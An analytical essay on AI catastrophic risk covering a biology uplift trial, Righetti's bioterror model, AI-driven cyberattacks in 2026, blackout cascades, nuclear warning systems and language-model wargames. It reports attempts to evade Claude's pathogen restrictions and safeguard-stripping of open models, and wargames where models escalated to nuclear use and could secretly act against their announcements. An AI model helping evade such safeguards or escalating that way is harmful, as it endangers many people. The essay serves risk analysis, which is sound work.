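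| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The superforecasters did best, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, although there were only 17 virologists. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

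Experts had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did. The most likely explanation is that good answers to written questions are only part of what a beginner needs. Someone who has never kept cells alive may not notice when something goes wrong, or may not know what to ask about it. Aum Shinrikyo's head of biology, a trained scientist, had a similar difficulty with an unfamiliar kind of microbe.

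The trial may understate or overstate the danger. There were so few successes that a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone undetected, though the jump to 27% that the median forecaster expected would almost certainly have been detected. The trial tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since they were released. On the other hand, a terrorist would have to obtain materials and evade the police, and the participants had to do neither.

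The forecasters changed their minds only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a new trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. Even a fivefold advantage in the laboratory therefore only about doubled their original estimate. They evidently thought that other obstacles would remain.

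### Where the companies' thresholds stand

AI companies set their own thresholds for deciding what safeguards a model needs. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

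In a 2025 statement that Righetti quotes, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That July, as a precaution, it began treating one of its products as if it could already give such help.

Gates's statement that AI has crossed "danger thresholds" in biology is therefore fair if he means the lower ones. But companies often treat a model as past a threshold only because they cannot rule out the danger. That is a sensible reason to add safeguards, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. The trial provides more direct evidence about novices, though it covers only older models.

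Anthropic's experience also suggests that novices may not be the main concern. According to Mother Jones, the company's September report on misuse describes five cases in which foreign scientists tried to get around Claude's restrictions on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Anthropic refused to help and closed their accounts, but noted that their motives may have been innocent. Such scientists already have much of the practical skill that the trial participants lacked. Moulange likewise argues that work on AI and biology has focused on the wrong threat actors.

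### How many people would try

AI could also make an attack easier to organize. AI Impacts observes that large projects have always needed many people's labor, which holds back projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. Mass murder is an extreme example. If AI does most of the work, a killer needs fewer accomplices, who might lose their nerve or call the police. AI Impacts concedes that it does not estimate how strong this effect is.

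Righetti tries to quantify this risk. His model covers "lone wolves", individuals or very small groups who set out to cause an epidemic. He starts with the number of people worldwide with various kinds of education, then estimates how many of them could make a virus, how many of those the authorities or other safeguards would stop, and how many would try in a given year. Finally, he estimates the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about one in five, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

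He compares having no help from AI with having good coaching from it, both in the laboratory and in planning an attack. To meet the laboratory standard, AI must enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza in a trial. For planning, a panel of experts must judge the attack plans satisfactory. The models in the 2025 trial fell well short of the laboratory standard, at least for novices.

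| | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (range 146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000) |

AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year in this estimate. The expected deaths are lower than the chance of an epidemic multiplied by 2.5 million because they come from a simulation that draws each number from a range. If AI also helped to discover dangerous new viruses, the estimate would rise from 14,000 to 50,000.

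Coaching multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only about seven, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack. He assumes that in any year about three in ten million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try to make such a virus, compared with fewer than one in ten million people with only a bachelor's degree, even with AI's help. With a one-in-five chance that an attack causes an epidemic, his epidemic estimates imply roughly one completed attack every 130 years without coaching and one every 20 years with it.

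These rates are the weakest part of the model, and if half as many people are willing, the risk is half as large. There are very few historical cases from which to estimate them, all from a time when the work was harder. Righetti allows for the work becoming easier by doubling the rate for people without a doctorate in biology once they have AI coaching. His estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and his ranges are about that wide.

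Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower numbers: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths. These are close to the results of the 2025 study, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti with his survey and both projects drew on the same small field of specialists. The estimates also differ in scope. His leaves out states, which have been responsible for nearly all deaths from biological weapons, while the institute's covers states and accidents too.

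### Defenses

The experts in the 2025 study thought that fairly ordinary precautions would remove most of the extra danger from AI. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4%, close to the estimate without that AI capability, if companies kept their most advanced models under their own control and protected them against jailbreaks, and if the law made suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

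Both precautions have weaknesses. Researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign 72 regulated proteins and tested the designs against the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The programs missed many of them, and one caught only 23%, according to NDTV Profit's *Bill Gates Raises Alarm Over AI's Potential Role In Bioterrorism*. The researchers worked on fixes with the screening companies, so in this case defenders found the weakness first. Proteins also don't spread from person to person, so missing such an order would not by itself cause an epidemic.

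Open models are harder to control because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Gates wants every model, including open ones, to have monitoring that users cannot turn off, but it isn't clear how anyone would enforce this on a file that people can copy and alter. If open models become good enough to coach an attacker, the fall to 0.4% no longer applies, because the experts assumed that the best models would stay closed. Screening DNA orders would still help, because an attacker also needs physical materials.

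Other defenses work whether or not anybody used AI. At a Financial Times conference in November, Gates called for large-scale monitoring of air, wastewater and blood to detect new infections early, World Journal reports. Such monitoring would also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so it is worth paying for even if the fear of terrorists turns out to be exaggerated.

### From yearly odds to deaths

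If the risk of a human-caused epidemic stays at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic within 25 years is about 7%. At 1.5% a year, it is about 31%. So an increase that looks small in a single year turns an event that will probably never happen into one that a cautious government would plan for.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. The expected deaths this adds depend on how many people a typical epidemic kills, and the study gives only a minimum for that, 100,000.

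| Average deaths per epidemic | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 |
| 2.5 million | 30,000 |
| 20 million | 240,000 |
| 30 million | 360,000 |
| 440 million | about 5.3 million |

The last two rows correspond to the earlier example of a US–Russian war with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. An AI-assisted epidemic would have to kill 30 million people on average, about twice as many as Covid killed in its first two years, to equal the expected deaths from the explosions. It would have to kill 440 million, which would be unprecedented, to equal the expected deaths with famine included, and about 42 million to equal the yearly deaths from heat.

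The comparison depends on the worst epidemics, because they dominate the average. Suppose that nine out of ten human-caused epidemics kill 200,000 people each and the tenth kills 200 million. The average is then about 20 million deaths, and the tenth epidemic accounts for 99% of the expected deaths. An analyst who agrees with everything else but thinks the tenth epidemic would also kill only 200,000 gets an average about a hundred times lower. Surveys that use a threshold of 100,000 deaths can't settle this disagreement, however many experts take part.

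Even 12,000 expected deaths a year from biological misuse would justify considerable spending, though. Righetti values that harm at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's own policy. Those deaths are about a thirtieth of the toll from nuclear explosions in the example, so on his central estimates, AI-assisted lone attackers are a serious danger but a much smaller one than nuclear war.

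### Gates's comparison with natural pandemics

Bill Gates has made the boldest claims about this danger, and they grew stronger during 2026. In his annual letter in January, he called the use of open-source AI to design a biological weapon "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). By late August he put the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic, according to Tech Brew, and he repeated the figure on CNN in October. In September he told NBC that AI could lead to events that kill a billion people (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). He also told the New York Times that nuclear weapons look harmless by comparison, according to Mondo's *Stvorili su oružje za milijarde žrtava*.

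His reasons are that AI has passed thresholds in biology and that people can strip the safeguards from open models. Both suggest that the risk has risen, but they don't show why the number should be 50. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) quotes a passage from his August essay saying that AI will make it easier to design a deadly new disease, but the passage gives no figure.

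In January 2025, Gates put the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at 10 to 15%, Fortune (2025) reported. If he still holds that forecast, fifty times it is 500 to 750%, which cannot be an ordinary probability. It could be an average number of attacks, but that would mean five or more in four years, and Righetti expects about one in 20 years from lone attackers, even with AI coaching.

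A more charitable reading is that Gates means expected deaths. Suppose a natural pandemic kills 20 million people and a biological attack kills a billion. The attack is then 50 times as bad, so the claim is true if the two are equally likely. But his odds for a natural pandemic come to about 3 or 4% a year. The median expert thinks an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a tenth as likely as that, or at most about half as likely, and presumably thinks one that kills a billion is much less likely still.

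On these figures, a natural pandemic is still roughly two to twelve times as likely as a deliberate attack. The estimate is rough partly because Gates did not say how many people a disease must kill to count as a pandemic. He could still be right that a deliberate attack would be worse and that its likelihood is growing faster, but his figure of 50 doesn't support either claim.

Gates also puts misuse first among the dangers of AI. In a December letter to the new Congress, he again concentrated on people who misuse AI to attack others, according to *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026). He had told CNN in October that AI getting out of control was still "years away", but at the November conference he said it could become a serious worry soon, perhaps even with the next models. If that is right, he puts misuse first mainly because it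 is possible sooner, though not much sooner.

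## Cyberattack and malfunction: large harm without mass death

Biological weapons could take an enormous toll, but there are very few cases to study. There are far more cyberattacks to study. Criminals and governments already use AI to break into computers, and officials can count many of the victims, but reports of the large attacks of 2026 mention no deaths. Whether cyberattacks or accidental AI failures could ever match climate change or nuclear war depends on what happens after the break-in or failure.

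### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used programs such as ARTEX, which direct a group of agents to look for weaknesses in an organization's computers. Security testers were the first to use these programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, but criminals can run them cheaply on open models. The agents mostly find old, ordinary weaknesses such as default passwords. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some of the attacks breached systems or put services out of action.

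In 2025, NCSC analysts had already predicted that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase the number of attacks. On 30 November CISA, the agency's American counterpart, similarly said that the tools leave attackers' tactics and targets much the same but allow "greater speed and scale", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

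Japan has published the most useful count, because companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* counts 212 reports in July, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate. Since April the leaks have exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population. How much AI contributed is uncertain. According to *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article, AI tools probably helped with many of the attacks, but one attack on a cloud provider can also expose several companies at once. The 830 reports may therefore come from considerably fewer attacks.

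The most alarming episode of the autumn did little damage. In August, researchers at the security company Calif found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, that could let a stranger take over a server. They used an OpenAI model in an audit that OpenAI paid for. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*, people had known about this kind of bug for decades but thought it too hard to exploit, so AI made a real difference here. News of the flaws leaked early, and PHP's maintainers rushed out fixes on 21 October.

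Three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a few confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. This was partly because the flaws are harder to exploit on a live site than in a demonstration. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* reports that the security firm Dream Research found 25 breached servers in four countries. The firm also found AI tools among the attackers' software, but could not say exactly what the tools had done. Much of the visible disruption came from defenders switching off their own sites. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

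On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, probably the largest theft of its kind. The FBI blamed North Korea. Other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day, and Binance soon replaced about 95% of the missing assets with its own money, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). It is unclear how much AI helped the thieves. Binance first said the attacker might have got in through an engineer's compromised laptop, and its investigators later found further breaches. The FBI had blamed the same group for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so the group could already steal very large sums before tools like ARTEX came out in 2026. The worst harm may come from how the money is used, since North Korea probably spends stolen cryptocurrency on nuclear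 weapons and missiles.

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI to attack critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with little human involvement in the break-ins. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* connects the warning with breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. Officials suspect hackers affiliated with China, which rejects the accusation. The full extent of the breaches is unclear, but the known harm is exposed information. An intruder who can steal data from a power company's office network may still be unable to switch off the power.

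### The weaknesses in cryptography

The discovery with the widest potential reach was of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that scrambles data so that only the right recipient can read it, and that lets a computer check whether a message came from a bank or a software company. The US government announced the discovery on 2 December. In a joint statement three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so AI's contribution was to find what people had apparently missed.

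Nobody has reported any harm from the weaknesses so far. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He said 70% of British internet traffic already has the newer "post-quantum" protection, which the weaknesses do not affect, and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

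The US National Security Agency called the threat significant, though not yet immediate and widespread, and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports. This kind of cyber harm can be permanent. A company can restore a crashed computer from a backup, but it can't make exposed data secret again, and upgrading its encryption doesn't protect data that somebody has already copied.

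### Attacks on food, water and power

To kill many people, a cyberattack has to reach machinery that keeps them alive. Several recent attacks reached such machinery. In October hackers overheated the refrigerators in about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets. Food spoiled and some equipment caught fire, but the finance minister saw no risk to the country's food supplies, according to The Korea Times' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (2026). France later blamed Iran. Another attack warmed refrigerated stores of French blood plasma, but staff noticed and corrected the temperature (TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*).

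In July, a cyberattack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The plant in the small city of Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as they could. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and ran its equipment by hand (The Hacker News, *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). An attack on Poland's grid in December 2025, which Britain and the European Union attribute to Russia, could have cut off 500,000 people in winter if it had succeeded (Boston 25 News, *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*).

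There is no public sign that AI played a part in any of these attacks. Kevin Tellier, a French security engineer, said that a 15-year-old could have carried out the supermarket attack, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. That is worrying because it suggests that attackers running AI agents around the clock would breach many more such targets. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expects AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. But the damage from these past attacks stayed small for reasons that AI doesn't obviously remove. The attackers reached only part of each system, and people on site could often keep things running by hand.

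### When nobody means any harm

A fault in a widely used system can cause great harm without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers in airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. After ten days, roughly 99% of the machines were working again. Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

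An AI model used in many workplaces could spread a fault widely, and the fault might be harder to notice than a computer crash because a system can give plausible wrong answers for years. For example, Horizon, an accounting program that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Managers and courts believed it over the people who ran the branches, and most of the harm came from this failure to keep checking the software. More than 900 branch operators were convicted, and a public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

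Automated systems can also trigger harmful reactions in one another. On 6 May 2010 a program began selling a large number of stock market futures in Chicago. Other trading programs reacted to the falling price by selling too, and within minutes American shares had lost almost $1 trillion in value. The exchange's software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, prices began to rise, and shares recovered most of the loss within half an hour. AI agents that buy, sell and give each other instructions could fall into similar spirals in systems without a built-in pause.

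Silent errors are probably the likeliest way for malfunction to match climate change. Suppose people act on AI medical advice a billion times a year. If it killed one person in 2,000 whom a doctor would have saved, it would cause 500,000 deaths a year, about as many as heat does. But an error rate that high should show up in hospital statistics, and the lives that good advice saves would count on the other side. Matching nuclear war would take a much more sudden failure, of a kind that people could not repair in ten days. (A false alarm in a nuclear warning system is a separate case, because it could set off the weapons themselves.)

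### From a power cut to a catastrophe

In the usual account of such a failure, an attack or a fault cuts power across a whole country. Water pumps and sewage plants stop. Filling stations can't pump fuel, so trucks stop delivering food. Hospitals switch to diesel generators, which typically have fuel for a few days. As the weeks pass, people begin to die from dirty water, hunger and lack of medicines such as insulin.

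Each step follows reasonably well from the one before, provided the power stays off. Past power cuts suggest that this is the hard part.

| Power cut | Cause | People affected | Time to restore power | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | None reported |
| Northeastern United States and Ontario, 2003 | Power lines touching trees, after alarm software had failed | 50 million | Mostly within two days | About 90 in New York City |
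| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane Maria | 3.3 million | Up to 11 months | About 3,000 |

In Ukraine, engineers drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. A cyberattack usually leaves cables and transformers intact, so engineers can start restoring power once they bypass the computers. To keep a country dark for months, an attacker would have to break in again after every repair or destroy heavy equipment in many places. Some of that equipment takes years to replace. The attacker would probably have to do the same to neighboring countries to stop them from sending help. No cyberattack has come close to this, so a power cut lasting that long is the least plausible step from cyberattack to mass death.

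If the power did stay off, nobody knows how many people would die. Puerto Rico lost about one person in 1,100. The same share would be 300,000 Americans, or about seven million people worldwide. These figures may be far too low, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from outside. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a commission for Congress on the effects of a nuclear explosion high above the country, told a congressional hearing that the loss of nine Americans in ten was in the correct range. That much higher figure came from a novel. Estimates for the United States therefore run from 300,000 to about 300 million deaths, and there are no data from a rich country without power for a year to narrow that range.

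AI could strengthen the weak link by attacking many utilities at once and attacking again whenever engineers restored a system. The botnet that Amodei fears, which nobody could clear from the internet, would be well suited to this. A slower danger is that utilities let AI run their equipment day to day and lose the staff who know how to run it by hand. A few days after the attack in Minnesota began, CISA and its partners published advice on isolating vital systems and operating them manually, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). That advice works against both hackers and faulty updates, but only while utilities have staff who can still do the manual work.

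A long national blackout would also require an attacker who wants the power to stay off. Criminals need victims who can pay, and states fear retaliation, so such a blackout would appeal mainly to a country already at war or to the kind of group that has so far lacked the skill to cause one.

### The speed of attack and the speed of repair

Attackers now move faster than the people who have to stop them. The security company Elastic found that intruders used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, MeriTalk reports. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour (Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026)). Obscurity used to protect small organizations because skilled hackers had better targets, but AI agents can attack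 small organizations as well. In April the British government said that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling about every four months, twice as fast as before, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

Defenders have the same tools, and they seem to have made the two most important discoveries of the autumn before attackers did. Calif found the PHP flaws more than two months before the public heard of them, and the internet company Cloudflare had protection running for its customers about nine hours before the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government about the weaknesses in cryptography before anyone is known to have used them.

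But a fix protects only the systems where it has been installed. On the day the PHP fix came out, more than a third of PHP websites used versions too old for the official release, and Protos cites an estimate that over 800,000 hosts will never get a fix. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, whereas NCSC guidance gives organizations until the start of 2031 to complete only the most urgent part of that work. Some refrigerators in French supermarkets need a technician with a USB stick for every update, and small water utilities often have no security staff. AI has helped attackers and defenders find flaws much faster, but the pace of repairs still depends on staff and budgets.

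This lag may be temporary. Jake Williams of Hunter Strategy told WIRED that more old flaws will surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit", according to The Vanguard USA. If he is right, defenders could eventually clear much of the backlog. Until then, updating software automatically on every machine at once would shorten the lag, but the CrowdStrike fault spread in just that way. Sending each update to a few machines first would catch most such faults, but it would also give attackers some hours to study the fix before other machines receive it.

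### Money, lives and permanence

Cyberattacks already do financial damage on a national scale. They cost British organizations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News, or roughly half a percent of GDP. The government's new national "Cyber Shield" and a center for finding vulnerabilities will receive a combined £130 million (ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*), less than 1% of one year's losses. The attacks are also frequent. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, before the autumn rise. Almost anybody with a bank account or a medical record can be a victim.

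They cause far fewer deaths than either benchmark, and the damage isn't permanent, apart from lost secrets and whatever North Korea builds with the money. Only something like the long blackout could change this, and whether it would depends heavily on the death toll, which is uncertain. If a year without power killed 300,000 Americans, the country would have to suffer more than one such blackout a year to match the world's deaths from heat. If it killed 300 million, a yearly chance of 1 in 600 would be enough.

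## War, nuclear command and the seizure of power

Criminals and lone attackers have so far killed few people with advanced technology. Governments caused nearly all the deaths from gas, bombing, and nuclear and germ weapons, and they own today's deadliest weapons. So it matters a good deal what governments could do with AI that obeys them, and what people could do if they used such AI to take over a government.

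AI affects the danger of nuclear war by changing its probability, possibly in either direction. If AI raised the illustrative 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a full US–Russian war by a tenth, it would add 36,000 expected deaths a year from the explosions, and more than 500,000 if the famine models are right. Righetti's estimate for AI's help to lone attackers with viruses is about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A rise in the odds of nuclear war too small for anyone to notice could therefore do more harm than all of those attackers, and a similar fall could do more good than stopping them.

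### Warning systems and the people who trust them

AI could make false alarms rarer. American early-warning systems already track possible missiles semi-automatically, but people interpret the sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to estimate from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors. Such software might well have identified the sunlit clouds that caused a Soviet satellite to give a false alarm in 1983.

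Agahi worries more about the next step, deciding whether a launch is an attack. That takes knowledge of the political situation, which a system that reads sensors may lack. Petrov drew on such knowledge in 1983 when he doubted that a real attack would be so small. Training data is also scarce because no country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so the software has to learn from tests and space launches.

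A system with fewer false alarms could be more dangerous if people trust its alarms more. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and an old system gives a false alarm once in ten years. About 99 in 100 alarms are false, and its operators learn to doubt them. A new system gives a false alarm only once a century. Ten out of eleven alarms are still false, but an officer who has gone a career without one may believe the first he sees. If officers become more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the new system makes accidental war more likely.

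AI used outside the nuclear forces can also raise the risk of nuclear war. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. A state might use AI to hack a satellite to help it fight a conventional war, and the other side might mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. If AI also speeds up the fighting, leaders have less time to find out what the hack was for. SIPRI adds that a system can bias a commander towards acting if it recommends an action without giving reasons the commander can understand.

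### Hidden missiles and automatic launch

A country that can hit back after a surprise attack has less reason to fear one, and less reason to shoot first. Its ability to hit back depends on weapons the enemy cannot find, mainly submarines and missiles on trucks. Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could make a disarming first strike feasible by the mid-2030s.

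Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours why they doubt that AI will make nuclear submarines easy to find. Radar hardly works in seawater, the oceans are getting noisier, and submarines are getting quieter. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that they sometimes collide. AI could combine readings from thousands of sonars, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the navy being tracked can jam the signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

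An attacker also has to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If AI gave an attacker a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten would be about 60%. Even at 99% each, it would be only about 90%, and few leaders would attack at those odds.

Winter-Levy does allow for brief windows of opportunity. The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, and a sudden leap in AI might leave the other side no time for countermeasures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make a state quick to strike in a crisis.

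A frightened government might also automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union partly did this with Dead Hand, which monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer, so a person still made the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, fear that a state could use a fully automatic version to bully others. Ordinary nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying one out would be suicidal, but fear of that outcome would not stop a machine from launching.

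Researchers tested whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when a computer controls the launch. More than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the launch, and in the other a computer did. When the computer was in control, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to favor abandoning Estonia's defense, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. Most people's answers did not change, and reading about a threat is not much like receiving one. Still, the experiment shows a motive to build such a system, or to pretend to have one. Removing human control can make the threat more believable, but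 it would also prevent anybody from correcting a false alarm.

### Promises of human control

All of the nine nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements up to July 2026, which differ in scope. The United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" both for informing the president's decision and for carrying it out, a commitment the Trump administration renewed in May 2026. China agreed with the United States in 2024 only that humans should control the decision itself. Russia says human judgment plays a decisive role, but it opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in treaties because international law does not clearly define them.

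The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not actively discussing enforcement. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* likewise finds that states agree on the principle of keeping a human in the loop but not on what it requires in practice. A government could technically keep such a promise and still lose most of its benefit, because a president with a few minutes to decide and nothing to read except an AI system's summary would still count as a human in the loop.

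Nuclear uses of AI are not a priority at the Pentagon for now. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because leaders rely on plans and intelligence reports in a crisis.

### Language models in wargames

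Several groups of researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries or asked them what a real country should do. In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight nations over 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at the start and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. But most actions were peaceful, and nuclear ones were rare outliers, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

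Newer models went much further in a tournament of 21 games that Payne (2026) ran at King's College London for *AI Arms and Influence*. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

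| Share of its games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row includes simulated accidents as well as deliberate choices. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. But GPT-5.2 had already picked extreme actions in both cases. It used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it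 was losing.

The largest test so far produced milder results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises, and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times by picking from a fixed list of options. In the crises, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose to either threaten or use them 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

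Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in this test, although its predecessor did so in 86% of Payne's games. Part of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions would do so at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest probably comes from the setting. Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, they could lose, and their instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. People who play a reckless leader in a game may also fire weapons they would never fire in real life.

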